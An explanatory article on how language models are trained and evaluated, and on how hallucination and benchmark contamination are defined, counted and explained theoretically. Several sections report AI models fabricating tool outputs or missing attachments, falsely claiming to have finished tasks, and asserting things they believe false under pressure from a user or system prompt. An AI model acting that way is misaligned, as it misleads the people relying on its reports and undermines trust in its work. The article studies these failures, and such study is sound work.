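# Hallucination and data contamination in language models: how both are defined, detected and measured in real use

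## How language models are trained, tested and put to use

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do the coding and office assistants that companies build on the same models. These systems fail in two ways that look like competence. They fluently state false or unsupported things, which is called hallucination, and they score well on tests whose answers were in their training material, which is called contamination.

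An employee might ask a company assistant, "How much notice do I have to give before parental leave?" The assistant searches the staff handbook, the wiki and the policy files, then writes a reply with a link to its source. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Bloomberg ran for a month, during which 55 users in operations, legal, support and similar roles asked it about 4,000 questions. Internal tools like this are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, which are systems in which a model works through several steps with the help of software tools, and found that 52% of the deployed systems mainly served the company's own employees.

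### From web text to assistant

Developers start with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to whichever token really came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

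where θ stands for the weights, x for a text of T tokens from the collection D, and x with the subscript "<t" for everything before token t. Suppose a web page contains the words "employees must give eight weeks' notice", and the model, having reached "eight", gives "weeks'" a probability of 0.3. That position contributes ln 0.3, about −1.2, to the sum. A small change to the weights that lifts the probability to 0.4 raises the contribution to about −0.9, so the training algorithm moves the weights that way. The page may be ten years out of date or simply wrong. The formula has no term for that.

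OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) bases its explanation of false answers on the fact that pretraining text contains examples of fluent writing but no labels for true and false. Spelling and closing brackets follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and if a person's birthday appeared rarely or never in the training text, a model can still produce a plausible but wrong date.

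OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between roughly March 2013 and May 2026, material from partners, text that other models generated, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings. The summary lists kinds of source and almost no individual documents, so an outsider cannot look up whether a particular exam paper was included.

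Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers published the data for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage trains the model to handle long documents.

A pretrained model continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and apply the same next-token objective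 as in pretraining, but only to the response tokens.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a version in which human labelers rank several answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as scores for the language model's new answers. A labeler who cannot check a fact may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, and the reward model then learns to score confident answers higher. Mathematics and code allow a stricter standard because a program can check the result. Olmo 3's developers used such checkable rewards. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to make its models reason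 at length before they reply, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no material entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and warns that the models may lack information about later events. Collection can end at different times for different kinds of data, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's web crawl ended around May 2026, but other data collection ran to as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale. Because of the cutoff, the company assistant's model cannot have learned a leave policy that the company rewrote last week. Any public test that predates the cutoff may have been in the training data.

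### What a benchmark score is, and who relies on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. It has four parts: the items (individual questions or problems), a reference answer for each, a scoring rule, and a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and limits during the test. In the simplest case, multiple choice, the scoring rule compares the model's chosen letter with the correct one, and the score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Free-text answers need a grader, which can be a human expert or another language model working from a list of criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

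The company could build a benchmark of its own from real questions, with answers that the personnel department has approved. Bloomberg's engineers did something close to this. They took about 500 questions from the pilot, had experts mark documents sufficient to answer each one, and counted how often the assistant cited at least one of those documents. A larger open model with a plain prompt managed 73%, with a margin of 3.9 points either way, from the usual formula for a proportion p over n items:

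$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Two models three points apart on a test of that size may therefore be equally good.

That margin covers only chance variation in which questions were asked. The harness, the software around the model, can matter far more. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the Arc Prize Foundation, with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Forlini also tracked changes to the figures in OpenAI's launch announcement. On one mathematics benchmark, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, but the initial drop was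 nearly ten points.

Developers nevertheless use benchmark scores to steer training. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of benchmarks to test small trial models and so decide which data to train the large one on. Vendors use the scores to win customers, and buyers use them too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement among the decisions that sound evaluations should inform. The people who choose models for products seem to be warier of benchmarks. *More than Marketing* (2024), a study of practitioners in research, product and policy work, found them comfortable using benchmarks to rank models. But the product and policy staff often found existing benchmarks insufficient for decisions about real use, and built internal tests or turned to other kinds of evaluation.

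Test scores also affect whether and how a company releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests of whether the model crosses thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 stayed below that threshold and released it with the same level of protection as its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before launch.

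All of these uses assume that the score stands for something beyond the test. The term for this is *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. *External validity* concerns whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. A benchmark might accurately measure skill at answering written questions about employment law but still predict little about how an assistant would perform when working from one firm's untidy wiki.

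### What changes when real people use the system

The company's documents were never on the public web, so software has to supply them to the assistant's model when a user asks a question, a step called retrieval. In the Bloomberg design, the software sends each query in parallel to several collections (wikis, policy manuals, technical documentation), each with its own search engine. It then gives the model the question and the most relevant documents, and the model writes an answer with citations. Web search works the same way, with the internet as the collection. With tools, the model can also draw on anything else that software can query, such as a task list or a database.

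A small experiment gives a sense of how much this contributes. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit AI*, put 80 questions about an invented workplace to the same model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, in three set-ups. The model scored 23% with no access to the workplace, 60% with document retrieval, and 86% with documents, task records and chat messages. The task records and chat messages helped most with questions such as who owns a feature and when it is due, where the owner is in the specification and the date is in the task tracker. The workplace had only three documents of just over a hundred words each, and each question ran only once per set-up, so the exact figures will not transfer to other settings. Most of the 23% came from abstentions, replies in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Sixteen of the 80 questions had no answer anywhere in the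 workplace, and the scoring rule counted abstaining on them as correct. Those sixteen account for 20 of the 23 percentage points, so without access to the workplace the model answered almost none of the other questions correctly.

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and Varhade (2026) stress in *WinSyn* that company information sits in emails, chats and documents that keep changing and may contradict each other, and that existing benchmarks often miss this. An assistant might retrieve both last year's leave policy and this year's. People also rarely ask for everything in one clear message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared complete single instructions with the same kind of task spread over a conversation, and found that performance dropped by an average of 39% across six tasks. The models made assumptions early, committed to a solution too soon and did not recover. The 15 models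 tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may well be different today.

The largest difference is that production traffic, meaning the requests real users send to a deployed system and its replies, comes without reference answers. If the assistant wrongly tells an employee that eight weeks' notice is enough, no scoring rule marks the answer as wrong, and the mistake is discovered only when a manager rejects the request, if at all. Pan and colleagues found the same difficulty across industries in 2025. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 75% worked without a benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Among survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs. For one system that prepares insurance approvals, the feedback came much later, as financial losses and delays for patients.

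Developers turn production traffic into tests, but they usually select the difficult cases. OpenAI, for example, measures factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing one. This deliberate selection makes the error rates much higher than in production, and OpenAI warns against reading them as production rates.

### Two failures, one in use and one in measurement

Hallucination is, roughly, content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. OpenAI researchers, including Adam Tauman Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three wrong dates for his birthday. Similar errors occurred in an office setting in the Bloomberg pilot, which produced plausible web links that appeared in none of the retrieved documents and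 citations of real documents that did not contain the information attributed to them.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers other than through the ability the test is meant to measure. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases in which midtraining data contained the evaluation itself. When researchers then applied reinforcement learning to such models, spurious rewards worked as well as true ones. This is much easier to explain if the answers were already in the weights than if the models were learning to solve the problems. Governments are also concerned about contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

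Hallucination is an error that appears when a model is used, and contamination distorts the tests that should have warned of it. Suppose a company picked a model to answer employees' questions from a leaderboard of public question-answering tests, and part of those tests had leaked into the training text. Some of the score then reflects recall, which does not help the model answer questions about a leave policy that was never in its training text. The company learns of the model's errors from its employees. A score can also miss the problem without leakage. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than the model before it, but slightly more prone to hallucinate factual claims.

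## What counts as a hallucination

Content presented as fact can be a hallucination because it is false or because it is unsupported, and graders check for each separately. False content is a factuality error, which graders find by comparing the reply with facts about the world. Unsupported content is a faithfulness error, which they find by comparing the reply with the documents, tool outputs or instructions the model had to work from.

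Being faithful to a source and being true are separate checks, and a reply can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a company raises its notice period for parental leave from eight weeks to twelve but doesn't update its handbook. An employee asks the company's assistant about the notice period, and it retrieves the handbook page and answers "eight weeks", with a link. That answer is faithful but false, and someone needs to correct the handbook. If the assistant answers "twelve weeks" with the same link, perhaps because many handbooks in its training text say twelve, the answer is true but unfaithful, since the linked page contradicts it. This answer is better for the employee this time, but it points to a fault in the assistant, which may later contradict a page that is correct.

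Researchers first defined hallucination as a lack of faithfulness to a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation from around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. They call such a passage *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. As models became more capable, researchers began to use the word for false statements in general, so specialists can now disagree about whether a reply is a hallucination. In the paper's example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher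 might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not.

Their remedy is to make evaluators state what they are comparing the reply with. The evaluator breaks a reply y to an input x into its separate claims, C(y), and chooses a reference world W, such as the handbook or the personnel department's current rules. A conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources disagree. A truth function T then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and

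$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

An output counts as a hallucination if even one of its claims is false according to W, the source it is checked against. "Twelve weeks" is a hallucination only if W is the handbook, and "eight weeks" only if W is the current rules.

Definitions differ on whether an "unknown" claim, one the source neither supports nor contradicts, counts as a hallucination. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a capital, which the retrieved document contradicts, and a population of two million, which the document never mentions. They label the capital false and the population unknown, and only the false capital makes the reply a hallucination. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for systems that describe images, has stricter annotation rules. They count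 "This is a beach in Thailand", written about a generic tropical beach, as a hallucination even though it may be true, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The stricter rule seems right for an assistant that cites documents, because readers assume that a linked page supports the sentence it accompanies.

### Forms found in deployed systems

False citations are a familiar form of hallucination, and the Bloomberg pilot produced two kinds. Some links led to pages that do not exist, which is a factuality error. Other citations pointed to real documents that did not contain the cited information, which is a faithfulness error that software cannot detect if it only tests whether links open.

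A model can also invent part of its input. For example, a user writes "summarise the attached contract", forgets to attach it, and receives a summary anyway. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, uses the term *input hallucination* for this and for replies that rely on tools the model does not have. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 for both, with 500 prompts each. In the tool prompts, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. A reply fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that the tool ran. In the other prompts, the user refers to something missing, such as an attachment, the text for an unfilled slot in a template or an earlier conversation. Anthropic calls these errors *situational* because they concern the model's circumstances, and contrasts them with factual hallucinations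 such as a wrong date. It built the tool prompts from cases in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated, so that model's results on them are worse than they would otherwise be.

*MIRAGE* (2026) studies the same failure with pictures. It removed the images from questions about images and counted how often models described one anyway without any sign of doubt. The paper argues that this differs from hallucination because the model has changed the task, rather than filling in a detail of a real one as it does when it invents a citation. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, since ordinary software can check whether an upload succeeded. But in both cases the user gets unsupported content presented as fact.

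Agents can also falsely report that they have completed work. Anthropic's help page *Claude is producing links that don't work* warns that Claude may claim to have sent an email or produced an external document when it has no access to the software needed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists hallucinated inputs and false claims of completed tasks as separate behaviours. They can overlap, as when a model invents a database's reply and then says the query succeeded. But an agent can also read every input correctly, finish half the job and report that it finished all of it. Such a report is a faithfulness error if it contradicts the log of tool calls, so it is easier to check than a claim about the world.

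An agent can hallucinate in its actions as well as in its text. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". *HalluClear* (2026), which classifies the errors of agents that operate screens, warns that almost any wrong click could be counted as a factuality error, because it could be blamed on ignorance of some fact about the interface. It therefore limits factuality errors to those caused by missing knowledge of the outside world, such as when an agent picks an arbitrary image because it doesn't know what a mandala looks like.

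### Errors that resemble hallucination

A grader can often tell that a reply is false without knowing why, and some of the possible causes have names of their own.

A reasoning error is a wrong step from correct facts. If the rule is eight weeks' notice and leave starts on 1 June, the deadline is 6 April. An assistant that quotes the rule correctly but gives 20 April has miscounted. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, and they exclude poor planning, ignored instructions and training that rewards confident answers. Their formula cannot make this distinction by itself, because it counts any false claim, including "The deadline is 20 April", whatever the cause. Graders can tell a reasoning error from a wrong picture of the world only when the reply includes the reasoning steps.

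Outdated knowledge is a separate case because the model may have learned the rule correctly before it changed. Presenting the old rule as current is a factuality error, but a dated statement such as "As of January 2026, the notice period was eight weeks" may be true. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators use a dated version of the reference source, which at least makes clear which kind of claim they are counting.

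Whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it would otherwise say. Anthropic uses a test called MASK, which establishes a model's own belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Because the test compares the model's answers with its own belief, a model can be honest and still wrong. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged them low in harm. Some cases fall between deception and simple error. Anthropic found a surprising number of these, in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

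A model may also accept a user's false premise. Anthropic tests for this by asking about the same premise directly ("Does X exist?") and in a question that takes it for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). It scores a model as dishonest if the model rejects the premise when asked directly but goes along with it in the other question. A model that accepts the premise both times more likely has the fact wrong. The model can hallucinate in either case, but supplying more facts is unlikely to help if it already answers the direct question correctly.

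### The case for "confabulation"

Hallucinating ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there, but a chatbot that makes up a birthday perceives nothing. Clinicians use *confabulation* for false accounts that fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive. That term describes the invented birthday well and distinguishes it from a lie. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) also draw this parallel in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, but only as an explanatory analogy, and they do not claim that models and human minds work alike.

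The word is too narrow to replace "hallucination" altogether. If an assistant has the handbook page in front of it and writes "ten weeks" for "eight", there was no gap to fill. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for one kind of error, which they identify by asking the same question in other ways:

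- If any rewording, change of instruction or change in how the software picks tokens brings out the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
- If nothing brings out the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.
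- If nothing brings out the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

They applied the test to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered factual questions without documents. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were classed as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the set of variations also included an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The labels could shift this way even if the replies to the original wording stayed the same. A user who received a confident wrong answer was still misled, even if the model would have shown doubt under another instruction. The labels are therefore more useful for identifying what might fix an error than for estimating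 how often users encounter one.

### What published studies have measured

The same review, from October 2026, examined what earlier researchers had meant by the word. Kim and colleagues collected all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. For each, they recorded the definition, whether the paper separated hallucination from uncertainty, and whether it tested if errors survive rewording. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers before describing their own proposal to them.

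Thirty-six papers (40%) counted any factual error as a hallucination, even if tentatively worded. Thirty-two (35%) counted only confident errors. Another 19 (21%) counted output unfaithful to a given text, and four (4%) counted replies that contradict themselves. "Reduces hallucination" may therefore mean fewer false statements in one paper and closer agreement with a document in another. Surveys from 2026 still differ. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations as incorrect "facts" stated with high confidence, while Lamba and colleagues include logical contradictions and do not mention confidence.

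Of the 24 authors, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The review reports that 23% of papers draw the distinction. Including four more papers that drew it but defined hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output raises the share to 27%. Both figures include papers that mentioned the difference without acting on it.

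This confusion affects results. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty gave average hallucination scores of 0.61 out of 1 to cases of expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. Scores varied between methods by more than these gaps, so the ranking is only a tendency. Still, a detector can look good on a mixed set of wrong answers largely by picking out those that already express doubt.

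The review selected papers by title, so it misses those that study the same errors under names such as "factuality". Its sample of 24 authors is also small.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the company grades 100 of its assistant's replies, and the software retrieved documents for every question. Eighty replies are true and supported. Eight are confidently false and contradict the documents, so they are hallucinations under every definition in the table below. The other twelve fall into the following four groups of three.

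An assistant can guess correctly without support from its documents. In this case, the documents do not mention notice for adoption leave, but the assistant says "eight weeks" and happens to be right. A grader who checks facts passes the answer, while one who checks whether the documents support it fails it. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, with the documents as the reference, the claim is unknown and does not count as a hallucination. Such guesses can be common. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites evidence that models' confident answers about absent images are often correct.

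*A hedged falsehood.* The handbook correctly gives eight weeks, and the assistant writes, "I think it may be twelve." This is a factual error and departs from the source, but the assistant was not confident and did not present it as fact. Liu and colleagues exclude claims hedged with "likely" as too vague to be proved wrong, though they would include "70% likely". If hedged claims are excluded, a developer could lower the count by training the model to put "I think" in front of everything.

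A model can faithfully summarize a document that is itself false, as when it answers "eight weeks" from an outdated handbook. Graders count this as a hallucination if they check the answer against the facts, but not if they check it against the document. The wording also matters, because "the handbook says eight weeks" is true whatever the current rule is.

Sometimes the fact itself is disputed. The company's guide says that the law entitles agency staff to time off, employment lawyers disagree, and the assistant repeats the guide. The reply is faithful to the guide, but whether it is false depends on whose view the grader adopts. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions with short, unambiguous answers, so their results don't cover such cases.

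| Definition | Correct guess | Hedged falsehood | Faithful summary of a false document | Disputed fact | Hallucinations in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the grader | 14 to 17 |
| Confident factual error | No | No | Yes | Depends on the grader | 11 to 14 |
| Unfaithful to the documents | Yes | Yes | No | No | 14 |
| Liu and colleagues' formula, with the documents as reference | No | No | No | No | 8 |
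| False or unsupported, presented as fact | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the grader | 14 to 17 |

The same replies therefore contain between 8 and 17 hallucinations. Two definitions can also give the same total but count different replies. If the grader treats the guide as correct on the disputed fact, "any factual error" and "unfaithful to the documents" both give 14, but they agree on only 11 of the replies.

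## How wrong answers and abstentions are counted

Graders who agree on which replies are wrong can still report different hallucination rates, because they may divide the wrong replies by different totals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, is a convenient example. Anthropic ran the model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, without web search or other tools. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 26.6%. Anthropic treats the 26.5% as the most direct measure of factual hallucination. But if the total is only the questions that Sonnet 5 did not answer correctly, the rate nearly doubles:

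$$\frac{26.5}{26.5 + 26.6} = 49.9\%$$

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, got 20.9% of the questions wrong and abstained on only 5.7%. That leaves 73.4% correct.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| questions the model attempted | 36% | 22% |
| questions the model did not answer correctly | 50% | 79% |

Mythos 5 has a lower rate of wrong answers than Sonnet 5 over all questions and over attempted questions, but a much higher rate over the questions it did not answer correctly. A company that wants to know how many wrong answers its staff will receive needs the rate over all questions. An employee who already has an answer would want the rate over attempted questions. The third rate measures how often a model answers instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. Mythos 5 usually answers, while Sonnet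 5 abstains about half the time.

A model can also lower its error rate without knowing more, by abstaining more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 35.0% of all questions wrong and about 49% right. Its successor, Sonnet 5, got fewer wrong because it abstained more, but it also got slightly fewer right. Anthropic says it had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, which may explain part of the result.

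### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The original test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the developers tried them on models from many leading companies to make sure they were hard enough. The resulting rates therefore apply to difficult questions. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

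A grader, itself a language model, then gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

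$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate here is the share of questions not answered correctly. Both formulas count a partially correct answer the same as an abstention, so a model's score is no worse if it gives a vague, partially correct answer instead of abstaining.

On the original test, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly. That is about 49% of all questions, which gives a net score of roughly −10. Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

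The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, then added new ones, so scores are not comparable with those from the original version. On the leaderboard for this version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting ranks first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

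A very accurate model can have a high hallucination rate because the rate excludes correct answers. Take 100 questions on which Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and abstains or is only partly right on 9. If it got one of those 9 right instead, its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 (57%) to 12 in 20 (60%), with no new errors. This also affects the company's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points to the Index through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate.

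A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, comes just behind the two Gemini models, at 8%, and another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

### Why training on true text still produces errors

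In an OpenAI paper of September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors explained mathematically where wrong answers come from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They claim that a pretrained model will generate errors even if its training text contains none, and they prove it by linking the task of writing valid text to that of recognising it.

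Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. All the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E. Now set the model a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in training, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model can take this test without extra training because it already assigns a probability to every text. It classes a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err with the subscript "iiv" be the share of test items that it misclassifies. Then

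$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies texts, minus two corrections.

Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone whose birth date is not in the model's training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know". A model trained on text that answers such questions with a date, and with no reason to favor any date, gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. Its only mistake is on the correct date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

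The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Any particular error is a test item with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly classes it as valid, the model must generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. The proof must also account for valid texts that the model wrongly classes as invalid. The model gives each of these a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability it assigns to texts below the threshold goes to errors.

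The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. For a true-or-false question it cancels the bound, and the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice. The other correction, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of training text they make up. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because a model that gave those texts too much or too little probability could improve its training score by rescaling their probabilities. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration after pretraining, but a model can lose it during reinforcement learning.

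### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the share of them that answer a question which training answers only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where the minimum is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

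The share of facts that appear only once in the training text approximates the share of questions about facts that are missing from it altogether. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if 20 of the first 100 birds a visitor sees in a forest are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

The corrections matter when there are few training examples. With a million examples, the term containing N is about 12 percentage points, so a once-seen share of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion examples, the term falls to half a point and the minimum error rate rises to about 19%. The bound is close to the best possible, since the paper describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the once-seen share.

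The theorem explains why models seldom get national capitals wrong, as these appear many times in training text. It doesn't explain invented references, a well-known problem, because authors publicise their work and most titles therefore appear several times too. Kalai and his co-authors suggest that the network is a poor way to store titles compared with a database. Letter counting is another such case. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before replying, spelled the word out and counted one.

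Several of the theorems' assumptions are unrealistic. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real text does, which should only add errors. A more doubtful assumption is that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when this assumption fails, but they don't prove it, and the rates could be lower instead. If users mostly ask about famous people, they will rarely ask about facts the model never saw. Real facts are also less random than the theorem requires, because a person's name or profession may give some clue to the answer.

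The largest gap is between a pretrained model and an assistant. The bound sets a minimum error rate only if δ is small, and post-training can make δ large by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and his co-authors point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list or with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The mathematics explains why a pretrained model gives wrong answers, but not why they remain after the later training meant to remove them.

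### When guessing pays

Kalai and his co-authors blame the scoring of tests. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and takes away t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t.

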